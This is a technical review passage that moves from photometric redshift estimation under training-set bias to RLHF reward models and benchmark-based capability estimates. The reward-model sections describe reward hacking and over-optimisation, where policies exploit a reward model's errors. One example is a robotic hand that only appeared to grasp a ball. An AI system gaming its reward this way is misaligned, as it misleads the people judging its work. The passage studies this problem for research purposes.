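The trainZ method shows how a useless estimator can score well. It ignores photometry and assigns every galaxy the redshift distribution of the training set. If the training set represents the target population, the true redshifts are random draws from that distribution, so their PIT values are uniform. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day is well calibrated in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days. In a 2020 comparison by Schmidt, Malz and colleagues, trainZ did better than the real photo-z codes on nearly every measure.

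Crafford and colleagues looked for measures that change as they should when the training data get worse. They ran trainZ and four real estimators on about 31,000 simulated galaxies with the noise expected after ten years of the Rubin survey. They made six training sets by approximating the selection rules of real spectroscopic programmes, and a seventh, representative set as a control. The table gives the percentage of outliers for trainZ and GPz, and the percentage of test galaxies for which another code, pzFlow, produced no estimate.

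| Programme imitated | Training galaxies | Outliers, trainZ | Outliers, GPz | No estimate, pzFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 195 | 7% | 25% | 97% |
| GAMA | 2,099 | 4% | 26% | 98% |
| HSC (combined surveys) | 14,253 | 4% | 26% | 0% |
| zCOSMOS | 32,089 | 6% | 0% | 82% |
| DEEP2 | 38,385 | 7% | 26% | 51% |
| VVDS | 80,845 | 8% | 40% | 44% |
| Representative control | 30,953 | 8% | 20% | 0% |

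By the count of outliers, trainZ beats GPz even with a representative training set, and GPz does best with the zCOSMOS sample, which has no galaxies above a redshift of about 1.5. Both results come from defining an outlier as an estimate whose error is more than three standard deviations from the average error. When the errors are widely scattered, the standard deviation is so large that almost no estimates count as outliers. By other measures, GPz did surprisingly badly with the zCOSMOS sample.

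The Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, two of the measures that compare a predicted distribution with the true one, both got worse as the training set covered less of the test population. The Wasserstein distance showed this link most clearly for GPz. The root-mean-square difference barely changed except with the two worst training sets. The Cramér-von Mises measure, which averages the squared gap between two cumulative distributions, was sometimes lower for worse estimates, because it can give a very wide distribution a lower value than a narrow one that is slightly off.

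The most informative measures are therefore of limited use in practice. The Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, as Crafford and colleagues used them, require the true probability distribution of each galaxy's redshift, which only a simulation can provide. The PIT requires only the true redshift, and Crafford and colleagues found it useful for seeing how an estimator fails. For example, it showed that GPz tended to underestimate redshifts when trained on poor training sets. In real data, however, the galaxies with known redshifts are unrepresentative, so an even spread of PIT values among them is weak evidence that the estimator works on the rest.

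Crafford and colleagues also found that coverage mattered more than the number of labels. The HSC set had fewer than half as many galaxies as the zCOSMOS set but covered nearly the whole range of redshift and brightness. pzFlow gave an estimate for every test galaxy when trained on the HSC set, but gave none for 44 percent of them when trained on the much larger VVDS set. A nearest-neighbour code in the study returned plausible-looking distributions even for galaxies unlike any in its training set, with no indication that the training set didn't cover them. pzFlow may have performed better in this study than it would on real galaxies, because the same algorithm generated the simulated ones.

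In a separate test, they thinned the training set by redshift alone. The paper gives a galaxy's chance of being kept as 1 − min(1, z₀/z), where z₀ is a chosen pivot, but this must be the chance of removal. Otherwise, z₀ = 0.1 would keep 90 percent of galaxies at z = 1 and remove all those below z = 0.1, when the test was meant to imitate the loss of distant galaxies. It would also contradict the statement that z₀ = 0.1 leaves few galaxies. The chance of being kept is therefore min(1, z₀/z), or 10 percent at z = 1.

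This thinning depends on the label, so it changes the relation between covariates and redshift. Most measures still hardly changed, except at z₀ = 0.1. A likely reason is that the photometry often narrows a galaxy's redshift to a small range, over which the chance of being kept is almost constant. The thinning matters more when the photometry fits two redshifts. For the elliptical at 0.3 and the spiral at 0.52 that look alike, a pivot of 0.3 keeps all the ellipticals but only 58 percent of the spirals, and the mean redshift of the labelled galaxies falls from 0.41 to 0.38. This smooth formula also cannot reproduce the effect of a spectrograph that misses a whole range of redshifts.

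### Calibration with self-organising maps

Researchers who study lensing don't need an accurate redshift for each galaxy if they know the mean redshift of each bin. Many of them estimate this mean with a self-organising map, a grid of cells that each start with a random set of colours. The algorithm takes one galaxy at a time, finds the cell with the most similar colours, and shifts the colours of that cell and its neighbours on the grid slightly toward those of the galaxy. The shifts get smaller and affect fewer neighbours as training goes on. By the end, each cell represents a small region of colour space, and neighbouring cells have similar colours.

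The analyst then assigns every labelled and target galaxy to its closest cell. The estimated mean redshift of a bin is

Σ N_target(c) · z_mean(c) / Σ N_target(c)

where N_target(c) is the number of the bin's target galaxies in cell c and z_mean(c) is the mean redshift of the labelled galaxies there. This is importance weighting with one weight per cell. It is also stratification, and Moretti and colleagues describe it as an extreme form, since early maps for galaxies had between 1,000 and 11,000 cells instead of five strata.

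If a cell has no labelled galaxies, the analyst removes its target galaxies from the study. In the small example, this means dropping the target cases at x = 3 and reporting the mean of the rest, 2.375. In many applications that would be the wrong quantity, because the analyst needs the mean of all the target cases. But a lensing study can use any selection of galaxies whose redshifts are known, so dropping the others makes its results less precise but need not bias them.

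Earlier studies had used such maps to reduce the error in a bin's mean redshift to about 0.01 or less, but Euclid's requirement at z = 1 is 0.004. Roster and colleagues tested the method on ten bins of simulated galaxies up to a redshift of 2.5. No bin met the requirement when they sorted target galaxies into bins by the mean spectroscopic redshift of their cell, but eight did when they sorted the galaxies by individual photo-z. At most six did after they altered the labelled sample to resemble the one from C3R2, a survey that deliberately targets poorly covered cells.

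One possible reason for the first result is that the same labels were used both to sort cells into bins and to estimate the bins' redshifts. If the few labelled galaxies in a cell happen to have high redshifts, the cell goes into a higher bin and its mean makes that bin's estimate too high. Sorting by individual photo-zs does not depend on those chance variations.

The drop from eight bins to six shows that realistic gaps in the labels still matter after calibration. The effect on cosmology may be mild. In a forecast based on lensing alone, Roster and colleagues found that most of the resulting errors in three cosmological parameters were below 0.1 standard deviations in the ideal case and 0.3 in the more realistic one. Both cases assumed an idealised survey, with ground-based images as deep as Rubin's should be after three years.

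### Tests on real surveys

The Rubin Observatory's first public data came from a smaller commissioning camera. In *Photometric Redshift Estimation for Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1*, Zhang, Charles and colleagues (2025) applied eight photometric redshift codes to these data. In the field with all six colour bands, the typical scatter was about 0.03 in units of 1 + z, and about 10 percent of estimates were badly wrong. Results were worse for faint galaxies and above a redshift of 1.2. The overall bias and scatter of the machine-learning codes met the survey's first-year requirements.

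That is a good start, but it mostly describes the brighter galaxies. The 6,778 training galaxies and 2,905 test galaxies came from a random split of the same reference sample. The training galaxies were no fainter than magnitude 24.6 in the i band, while the catalogue goes down to about 26.7. Because magnitudes are logarithmic, the faintest catalogue galaxies are seven times fainter than the faintest training galaxies, and by the scaling given earlier, a comparable spectrum would need nearly 50 times the exposure. A second test, on DESI galaxies in another field, included none fainter than magnitude 23.8.

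The labels were a compromise between quality and coverage. Only 53 percent of the reference galaxies had ordinary spectroscopic redshifts, while 34 percent had coarser ones from low-resolution spectra and 13 percent had photo-zs based on many bands. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of the labels were wrong, and they accepted these errors to have enough labels. They also required a detection in all six bands, which probably removed most of the very distant galaxies that are invisible in the bluest bands.

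Adding Euclid's near-infrared measurements improved the estimates above a redshift of 1.2. More informative covariates leave fewer galaxies with two plausible redshifts, so a skewed sample can do less harm. But requiring Euclid detections reduced the training set by about a quarter.

In *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts*, Valença, Nakazono and colleagues (2026) studied quasars, the bright centres of galaxies whose black holes are taking in matter, and estimated how much worse such scores would be on the target population. They compared eleven methods on S-PLUS, a survey of the southern sky in 12 bands, training on up to 121,626 quasars with spectroscopic redshifts and testing on 13,538 others. They also used a source-target classifier to weight the test errors toward quasar candidates without spectra.

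The table gives the results without weights, with weights raised to a power of about 0.36, and with full weights. TabPFN is a network pretrained on synthetic tables, and it takes the labelled quasars as part of its input. FlexZBoost is a density estimator built from decision trees.

| Measure | No weights | Weakened weights | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 100% | 30% | 1.6% |
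| TabPFN: quasars inside 90% intervals | 90.1% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| FlexZBoost: quasars inside 90% intervals | 88.3% | 84.2% | 79.4% |
| TabPFN: errors above 0.15(1 + z) | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| TabPFN: root-mean-square error | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Best linear model: root-mean-square error | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

An ordinary held-out test would have made both methods look better than they probably are on the candidates. It would also have hidden that TabPFN's intervals stayed reliable while FlexZBoost's did not. The 79.4 percent figure has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so FlexZBoost's decline is unlikely to be chance. The ranking by accuracy is much less certain, because full weights leave an effective sample of only about 220 quasars and one of the linear models then has a root-mean-square error statistically tied with TabPFN's by the study's criterion.

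Valença and colleagues limited the classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, as Tibshirani and colleagues did, so the weighted scores could hide a complete gap in the labels. They also acknowledge that they cannot test the covariate shift assumption with their data. Some of the candidates may not be quasars, and weighting real quasars cannot estimate the errors on those.

### Failed spectra and evolving galaxies

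All of these corrections assume that, among galaxies with the same covariates, the chance of having a label does not depend on redshift. Failed spectra are the clearest reason to doubt this. Moretti and colleagues, who cite Hartley and colleagues (2020) on this problem, note that galaxies with little star formation are less likely to give a secure redshift than those with bright emission lines. Secure redshifts are also scarce between about 1.4 and 2.5, the "redshift desert", because a strong oxygen line has moved out of the optical range and the strong ultraviolet lines have not yet moved in.

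Some spectra produce a wrong redshift rather than no redshift. Astronomers therefore give each spectrum a quality flag, based on features such as the strength of its lines, and discard the doubtful ones. This improves the labels but adds another selection. Target galaxies have no spectra, so the analyst cannot include those features in the propensity score or the map. The correction still works if the features carry no information about redshift beyond what the photometry provides, but in the redshift desert they clearly can carry more.

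If a share f of the galaxies in a cell fail, and their mean redshift differs by d from that of the successes, the mean of the labelled galaxies differs from the cell's true mean by f · d. Newman and Gruen expected a range of failure rates for faint objects that includes 20 percent. At that rate, a difference of 0.02 between failures and successes at z = 1 would produce an error of 0.004, the most Euclid allows.

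Such failures can matter even when they are uncommon in a bin. In the earlier example of two look-alike galaxies, the labelled mean is too high by 0.037 when half the ellipticals fail. The allowance at that redshift is 0.0028, so the bin would miss the requirement if more than about 8 percent of its galaxies were in cells like this one and there were no other errors.

Galaxies also evolve. Telescopes show distant galaxies as they were long ago, when they were younger and typically formed more stars. This causes no problem if labelled and target galaxies with the same covariates have the same range of redshifts and types, because the labels then already reflect the evolution. Problems arise when the covariates do not separate the bright labelled galaxies from a fainter population, as can happen with colours alone. Freeman and colleagues, who used only colours, recommend adding covariates such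 as size, shape, surface brightness and surroundings.

These simulations provide little evidence of how serious this is. Crafford and colleagues point out that real success rates also depend on properties such as star formation and stellar mass, which their mock surveys leave out. Their training and test galaxies also came from the same simulated universe, so any error in how that universe evolves affected both equally.

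### Random deep spectroscopy

The most direct test would be to observe a random sample of the target galaxies until nearly all have secure redshifts. If the photo-z error is 0.05(1 + z), or 0.1 at z = 1, astronomers would need about 2,500 such galaxies to measure a bin's mean error with a standard error of 0.002, half of Euclid's allowance. They would need about 27,000 if one estimate in ten were wrong by a full unit of redshift in either direction. Both numbers are far smaller than DESI's 60 million spectra, but DESI mostly observes much brighter galaxies.

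Getting redshifts for nearly all the targets would be harder than observing enough galaxies. If the average photo-z error of the failed galaxies could differ by as much as 0.2 from that of the successes, a failure rate above 2 percent could push the bias past the allowance. A larger sample with the same failure rate would not reduce that bias. Astronomers could instead reobserve a random subset of the failures for much longer, or in the infrared, where the missing oxygen line appears. If 500 of 2,500 targets failed, redshifts for a random 100 of those failures would let astronomers estimate how all 500 differ from the successes.

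Clustering offers a partial check. Galaxies tend to be near other galaxies, so if target galaxies crowd on the sky around spectroscopic galaxies at a certain redshift, many of the targets are probably at that redshift too. The spectroscopic galaxies do not need to match the targets in brightness or colour, so this method avoids the assumption that the other corrections share. But they must cover the same redshifts, so the method also has little data at redshifts where spectroscopy rarely succeeds.

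## Whether reward models face the same limits

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses. Developers fit it to people's choices between responses, then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As training continues, the responses become less like the ones that people judged, so the reward model's own estimates shift its target population. In redshift estimation, the target population stays fixed because astronomers' estimates do not change the galaxies.

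Some researchers treat this as ordinary covariate shift, with the advantage that the density ratio is known. Others think it is harder, because training moves the language model toward responses that the reward model overrates.

### Fitting a reward model

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to imitate example answers. This gives the initial policy π₁, where a policy is a language model seen as a distribution over responses. They sample two responses to each prompt from π₁, and a person picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model of such choices assumes that each response a to a prompt s has an unknown reward R(s, a), and that

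P(a₁ preferred to a₀) = σ(R(s, a₁) − R(s, a₀)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If one response's reward is higher by 1, people prefer it 73 percent of the time. If it is higher by 2, they prefer it 88 percent of the time. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average over all labelled pairs of

−log σ(R(s, a_w) − R(s, a_l))

where a_w is the response the person chose and a_l the other one. The loss is 0.31 for a pair in which the chosen response scores 1 higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Only differences between responses to the same prompt matter, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

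Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy π to increase the average of

R(s, a) − β · KL(π ‖ π₁)

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π₁, and β sets how much that movement costs. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

In reward modelling, the covariates are a prompt and two responses, and the label is the person's choice. The labelled sample comes from the policy π₁, but the target population is whatever the current policy produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on the training distribution and on the optimised policy's distribution.

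### A shift with a known density ratio

A reward model trained on responses from policy π₁ and applied to responses from policy π faces covariate shift if people's choice between two responses does not depend on which policy wrote them. The density ratio can be computed directly, because a language model assigns a probability to any response. For a response a to a prompt s, the ratio is π(a | s) / π₁(a | s), and for a pair it is the product of the two responses' ratios. These models also give every response a probability above zero, so there is no complete gap in support. This is of limited help in practice, because 100,000 labelled pairs will almost certainly not include a given response that π₁ produces once in a trillion attempts.

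Best-of-n sampling shows how quickly the labels lose their value. This method draws n responses from π₁ and keeps the one with the highest score. Let u be a response's score quantile under π₁, so that a response with u = 0.9 outscores 90 percent of the others. The best of n responses falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u to the power n. Since u is uniform under π₁, the derivative of that probability is the density ratio:

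w(u) = n · u^(n−1)

The second moment of the importance weight is n² / (2n − 1), so the effective sample size is (2n − 1) / n² of the actual one. When both responses in a pair come from best-of-n sampling, that fraction is squared.

| n | KL divergence from π₁ | Effective share, single responses | Effective share, pairs | Effective size of 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 44% | 19% | 19,000 |
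| 16 | 1.84 | 12% | 1.5% | 1,470 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.1% | 0.10% | 96 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.20% | 0.0004% | 0.4 |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. By that standard, 100,000 pairs are already too few for full weighting at n = 16.

Reinforcement learning can make the weights even more uneven. The ratio for a response is the product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word), so its logarithm is a sum of many terms. If that sum is roughly normal, the effective share for pairs is e^(−4·KL), which is about one part in 500 million at a KL divergence of 5.

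### Retraining the reward model with weights

Ackermann and colleagues apply Shimodaira's argument about misspecified models to the usual fit. As the number of pairs from π₁ grows, the fitted parameters approach the best ones for π₁. After the first training step, those generally differ from the best ones for the current policy, so Ackermann and colleagues call the fit inconsistent. This holds only if no reward model in the family matches human preferences exactly, which they assume.

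Their method multiplies each old pair's loss by its density ratio and refits the reward model. Refitting after every policy update would take too much compute, so they refit after every 100,000 training samples. They also make the current policy the new reference point for the KL penalty. The method needs no new responses or labels.

They prove that the weighted fit approaches the best one for the current policy if the weights never exceed some limit W. One term in their bound on the excess loss is

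W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

where C is the largest possible loss, N the number of pairs and δ the probability that the bound fails. For best-of-16 sampling W is 256, so with 100,000 pairs and δ = 5 percent this term is 2.2C. Since no loss exceeds C, the bound guarantees nothing at that sample size.

A toy experiment with a two-dimensional action and a bumpy reward function used a reward model with only four hidden units and applied the weights in full. Ordinary training improved the policy at first and then made it worse. Weighted retraining came close to the optimum in three rounds. This is good evidence for weighting when the model is too simple and the problem is small.

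For language models, Ackermann and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label the pairs and later to judge how often the trained policy's response beat a reference response.

| Task and policy | Standard training | Three rounds with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B (three seeds) | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
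| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are consistent, though only the first row was run with more than one random seed. When the small language model GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the verdicts, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

It is much less clear that the weights caused these gains. To limit variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, a very strong version of Shimodaira's flattening. As a result, a pair that the new policy is a million times more likely to produce gets a weight of only 1.014. This keeps nearly all of the effective sample size but makes the weighted loss almost the same as the ordinary one. In a single-seed comparison, standard training reached a win rate of 59.6 percent, and changing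 only the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5. The full method reached 68.6 after two rounds and 71.7 after three. Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0 to 74.3 percent with no clear trend.

The comparison has no run that refits the reward model with equal weights, so the last few points could come from the refitting itself. For example, a new fit may make different random errors, so that the policy can no longer exploit the old ones. The language experiments support retraining in stages more than they support importance weighting.

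### When training moves the policy toward errors

In the example with labels at x = 0, 1 and 2, suppose that y falls to 0 at x = 3, where the quadratic predicts 9. If 20 percent of the target cases are at x = 3, the predicted mean is too high by 1.8. But if someone uses the quadratic to choose the x with the highest predicted y, every case they choose is at x = 3, and the prediction is too high by 9.

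The same thing can happen well inside the support. Suppose a reward model is exact for 999 in every 1,000 responses from π₁, and scores the remaining one 5 points too high, which puts it above all the others. The mean squared error under π₁ is 0.025. Best-of-16 sampling picks one of the overrated responses 1.6 percent of the time, so the scores of the selected responses overstate their reward by 0.08 on average. With n = 1,000, it picks one 63 percent of the time, and the average overstatement is 3.2. If the faulty scores were 5 points too low, the mean squared error would be the same, but best-of-n sampling would almost never pick those responses.

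A small average error on the labelled distribution therefore does not guarantee a good policy. Fluri and colleagues, whom Ackermann and colleagues cite, state this in the subtitle of their 2025 paper, "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". Regret is the difference between the true reward of the best possible policy and that of the trained policy.

The density ratio still gives an upper limit. If e is the reward model's error on a response, the average error under the new policy is at most

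√(E_source[w²] · E_source[e²])

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound for RLHF that depends on the same two quantities, the error on the training distribution and a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. In the example with n = 1,000, the limit is 3.5 and the actual overstatement is 3.2. A galaxy survey would rarely come so close to the worst case, because nobody selects its galaxies for having overestimated redshifts.

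Training does not always lead a policy to the reward model's errors, however. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. They proved that wrong scores barely affect training if the initial policy is very unlikely to produce the responses that receive them. The longer training lasts, the lower that initial probability must be. If the wrong scores are off by 1 and each response's feature vector has length 1, guaranteeing a final policy within 1 percent of the correct one requires a probability below about one in a million for one unit of training time, and one in 24 billion for two.

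Shang and colleagues found that some reward model errors help training. Policy gradient methods can stall for a long time around mediocre responses that the initial policy often produces. A reward model that scores those responses too low can steer the policy past them to better ones. This error lowers the model's accuracy score, just as rewarding a bad response does.

This objection only partly weakens the case for treating RLHF as covariate shift. The weighting identity still holds, and weighting by the known ratio gives the correct average loss for the current policy. But the weights correct the reward model only for that policy. Further training moves the policy toward the reward model's remaining errors, producing a series of shifts, each depending on the last correction.

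Human labels can also be wrong where there are plenty of them. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained from human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. The people giving feedback preferred what looked like success. A reward model fitted to many such judgements will learn to reward the appearance of success, just as the stellar network learned astroNN's errors in age. Density ratios cannot correct this error.

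### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from π₁. Since human labels are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they kept 10 percent for testing. They used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern they call over-optimisation.

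They found that the gold reward R, measured from the initial policy, depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning respectively, the fitted curves are

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and take different values in each formula. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. That is better support than a fit to existing data, though the second formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

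Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold reward peaked later and at a higher value. A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner, as the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

The fall in the gold score is evidence about the cause. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent normal noise Z. The mean gold reward at a given score then rises with a slope of

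Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

which has the same form as the attenuation factor for noisy inputs. Under this model, choosing higher scores always increases the gold reward, just by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had some other distribution or something else was at work, and they mainly blame responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

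Some newer methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4-judged win rates serve as the gold reward. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall in win rate. Correcting for response length did not prevent the fall.

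### Limiting the KL divergence

The most common safeguard is a KL penalty, which limits the shift so that fewer responses lie where the reward model is unreliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had an effect similar to early stopping. The gold score levelled off sooner, but at any given KL divergence it was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Ackermann and colleagues found that tuning the penalty's strength improved standard training, but not enough to match their full method.

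The KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of risk. In the example where one response in 1,000 is overrated by 5, best-of-42 sampling has a KL divergence of 2.76 and overstates the reward by 0.2. A policy that produces the overrated responses half the time has the same divergence but overstates the reward by 2.5. A policy can also have a large divergence because of changes that affect neither score. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation, and advised against using KL divergence to compare methods.

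How large a divergence the labels can support was unclear until recently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among responses with normally distributed rewards, using M comparisons and a divergence of at most K. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is well below log(pM), the policy leaves some of the available improvement unused. If K is well above it, the extra divergence brings no further guaranteed gain. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising the limit by only about 2.3.

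Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward was approximately linear in √(log M), with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99 across settings. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in log M was practically as good, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The trend persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and full policy training to future work.

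In their theoretical construction, the gold reward levels off instead of falling. The proxy is the expected reward given the comparisons, so a response that no comparison covers gets the average score, and no response gets a high score without evidence. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured requires a reward model that does give high scores without evidence, so how the model scores responses far from the labelled ones matters as much as the number of labels.

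### Ensembles and shared errors

Another safeguard is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. This relies on the models making different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on held-out data. Their scores differed more once a policy had moved away from that data, so the preference labels had not determined how the models should score outputs there.

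Reward models disagreed more when they started from separately pretrained networks than when they shared a pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning. When one reward model selected the best of n responses, others with the same pretraining also overrated that response. Ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

Simple arithmetic explains why. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance V_s and an independent part with variance V_i, the average of m models has an error variance of

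V_s + V_i / m

If the shared and independent parts of the error have equal variance in a single reward model, averaging five models reduces the total variance by 40 percent, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50 percent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shared error. An error that raises every score for a prompt equally is harmless, because it does not change which response scores highest. An error that favours some responses over others remains after averaging, and training can exploit it. Disagreement between the models reveals only the independent part of the error.

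### New prompts, new policies and reasoning tasks

Developers usually judge reward models by how often they rank a better response above a worse one on a fixed benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished and from real users. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The best model averaged 84.1 percent overall, but only 66.3 percent on following precise instructions.

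Unfamiliar prompts are only one possible reason for the 20-point drop. On the old benchmark, a reward model has to pick the better of two responses, while on the new one it mostly has to pick the best of four. A model that is right 90 percent of the time on pairs would pick the best of four 73 percent of the time if its errors were independent. The change of format could therefore account for much of the drop.

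Results with actual policies are more informative. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the new benchmark closely tracked performance in best-of-n sampling. The scores predicted performance in PPO less reliably, and PPO results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different base model families. One plausible reason is that best-of-n sampling only selects among the initial policy's responses, whereas PPO can move the policy much further from its starting point. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the current policy's responses differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

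*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a clear case of these limits in generative reward models, which write their verdicts as text, in some versions after writing out their reasoning. When a policy was trained with a specially trained reasoning judge, its gold rating, computed from head-to-head comparisons, peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge had a rating of 542 at that step, so which judge looked better depended on when training stopped. In a separate experiment, the judge that was most accurate on fixed data was not the best one for training.

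Written reasoning may still help with unfamiliar inputs. The closest evidence concerns value models, which, unlike reward models, predict how likely the current policy is to complete a partial response with a correct answer. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared a discriminative value model, which outputs a number directly, with a generative one, which reasons in text first. Both were trained on the same set of mathematics problems.

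| Test problems | Shift from training | Error, discriminative | Error, generative | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | none | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH 500 | mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science) | high | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The generative version's relative advantage was larger on all three shifted sets. The errors did not rise steadily with the shift, possibly because success rates are easier to predict on very hard problems, where nearly all are close to zero. It is not known whether reward models would benefit in the same way. A value model predicts an outcome that experimenters can check by letting the policy finish, but a reward model predicts a human judgement. This experiment also changed the problems rather than the policy.

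### Weighted retraining against fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to project the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the projected gold reward is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so fresh labels add βd log k. The projection assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that distances add up. Under those assumptions the peak reward is proportional to k, because each stage simply repeats the first one's best gain. That cannot continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short.

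Ackermann and colleagues designed their method to avoid the cost of new labels and compared it with methods that also collect none from the gold model. An experiment that included fresh labels could show how much of the problem is ordinary covariate shift. It would start from a policy at a fixed KL divergence from π₁ and refit the reward model separately on the old pairs with equal weights, on the old pairs with density-ratio weights, and on fresh pairs from the current policy. The number of fresh pairs should equal the effective size of the weighted sample, which is about 1,470 for 100,000 old pairs and best-of-16 sampling. Training would then continue from the same policy with each reward model, for the same additional KL divergence.

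If covariate shift is the main problem, the weighted pairs should do about as well as the fresh ones, and both should beat equal weights. If the fresh pairs do much better, the old ones lack information about the current responses that weighting cannot supply. If the true reward soon falls even with fresh labels, training is exposing new errors faster than one round of labelling can remove them. All three reward models would share any systematic mistakes in the human labels, so people with more time or expertise than the labellers would need to judge the final policies.

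## Whether capability estimates face the same limits

A capability estimate is a number that evaluators infer from limited tests to describe what an AI system can do on tasks they have not given it. Testing every new model on everything is expensive, and much useful work is too long or too hard to score automatically. Evaluators therefore extrapolate from earlier models to stronger ones, from shorter tasks to longer ones, and from test tasks to real work. These extrapolations have different problems.

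### Predicting a full score from a few questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose it has N questions, and evaluators already have several earlier language models' answers to all of them. To save money, they ask a new language model only n of the questions and predict its score on the whole set. This is an ordinary regression in which each case is a language model. The covariates s_i are its results on the n questions (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and the label is its full score:

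predicted score = w₀ + Σ w_i · s_i

The earlier language models are the labelled sample, and the new ones are the target population.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, looked for the best way to choose the questions and fit the regression. Their method picks questions that are informative about the full score but overlap little with one another. It then uses kernel ridge regression with a quadratic kernel, which also weights pairs of questions, so answering both correctly can count for more than the sum of the two. They tested it on seven benchmarks, using 30 earlier language models and 10 percent of the questions.

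They then made the test harder by fitting the predictors only on language models from the bottom 50 or 70 percent of the ranking and testing them on the top 30 percent. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar ability | Fitted on bottom 70% | Fitted on bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression on selected questions | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Anchor Points (weighted average of typical questions) | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
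| gp-IRT (model of ability and difficulty) | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Plain average over random questions | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
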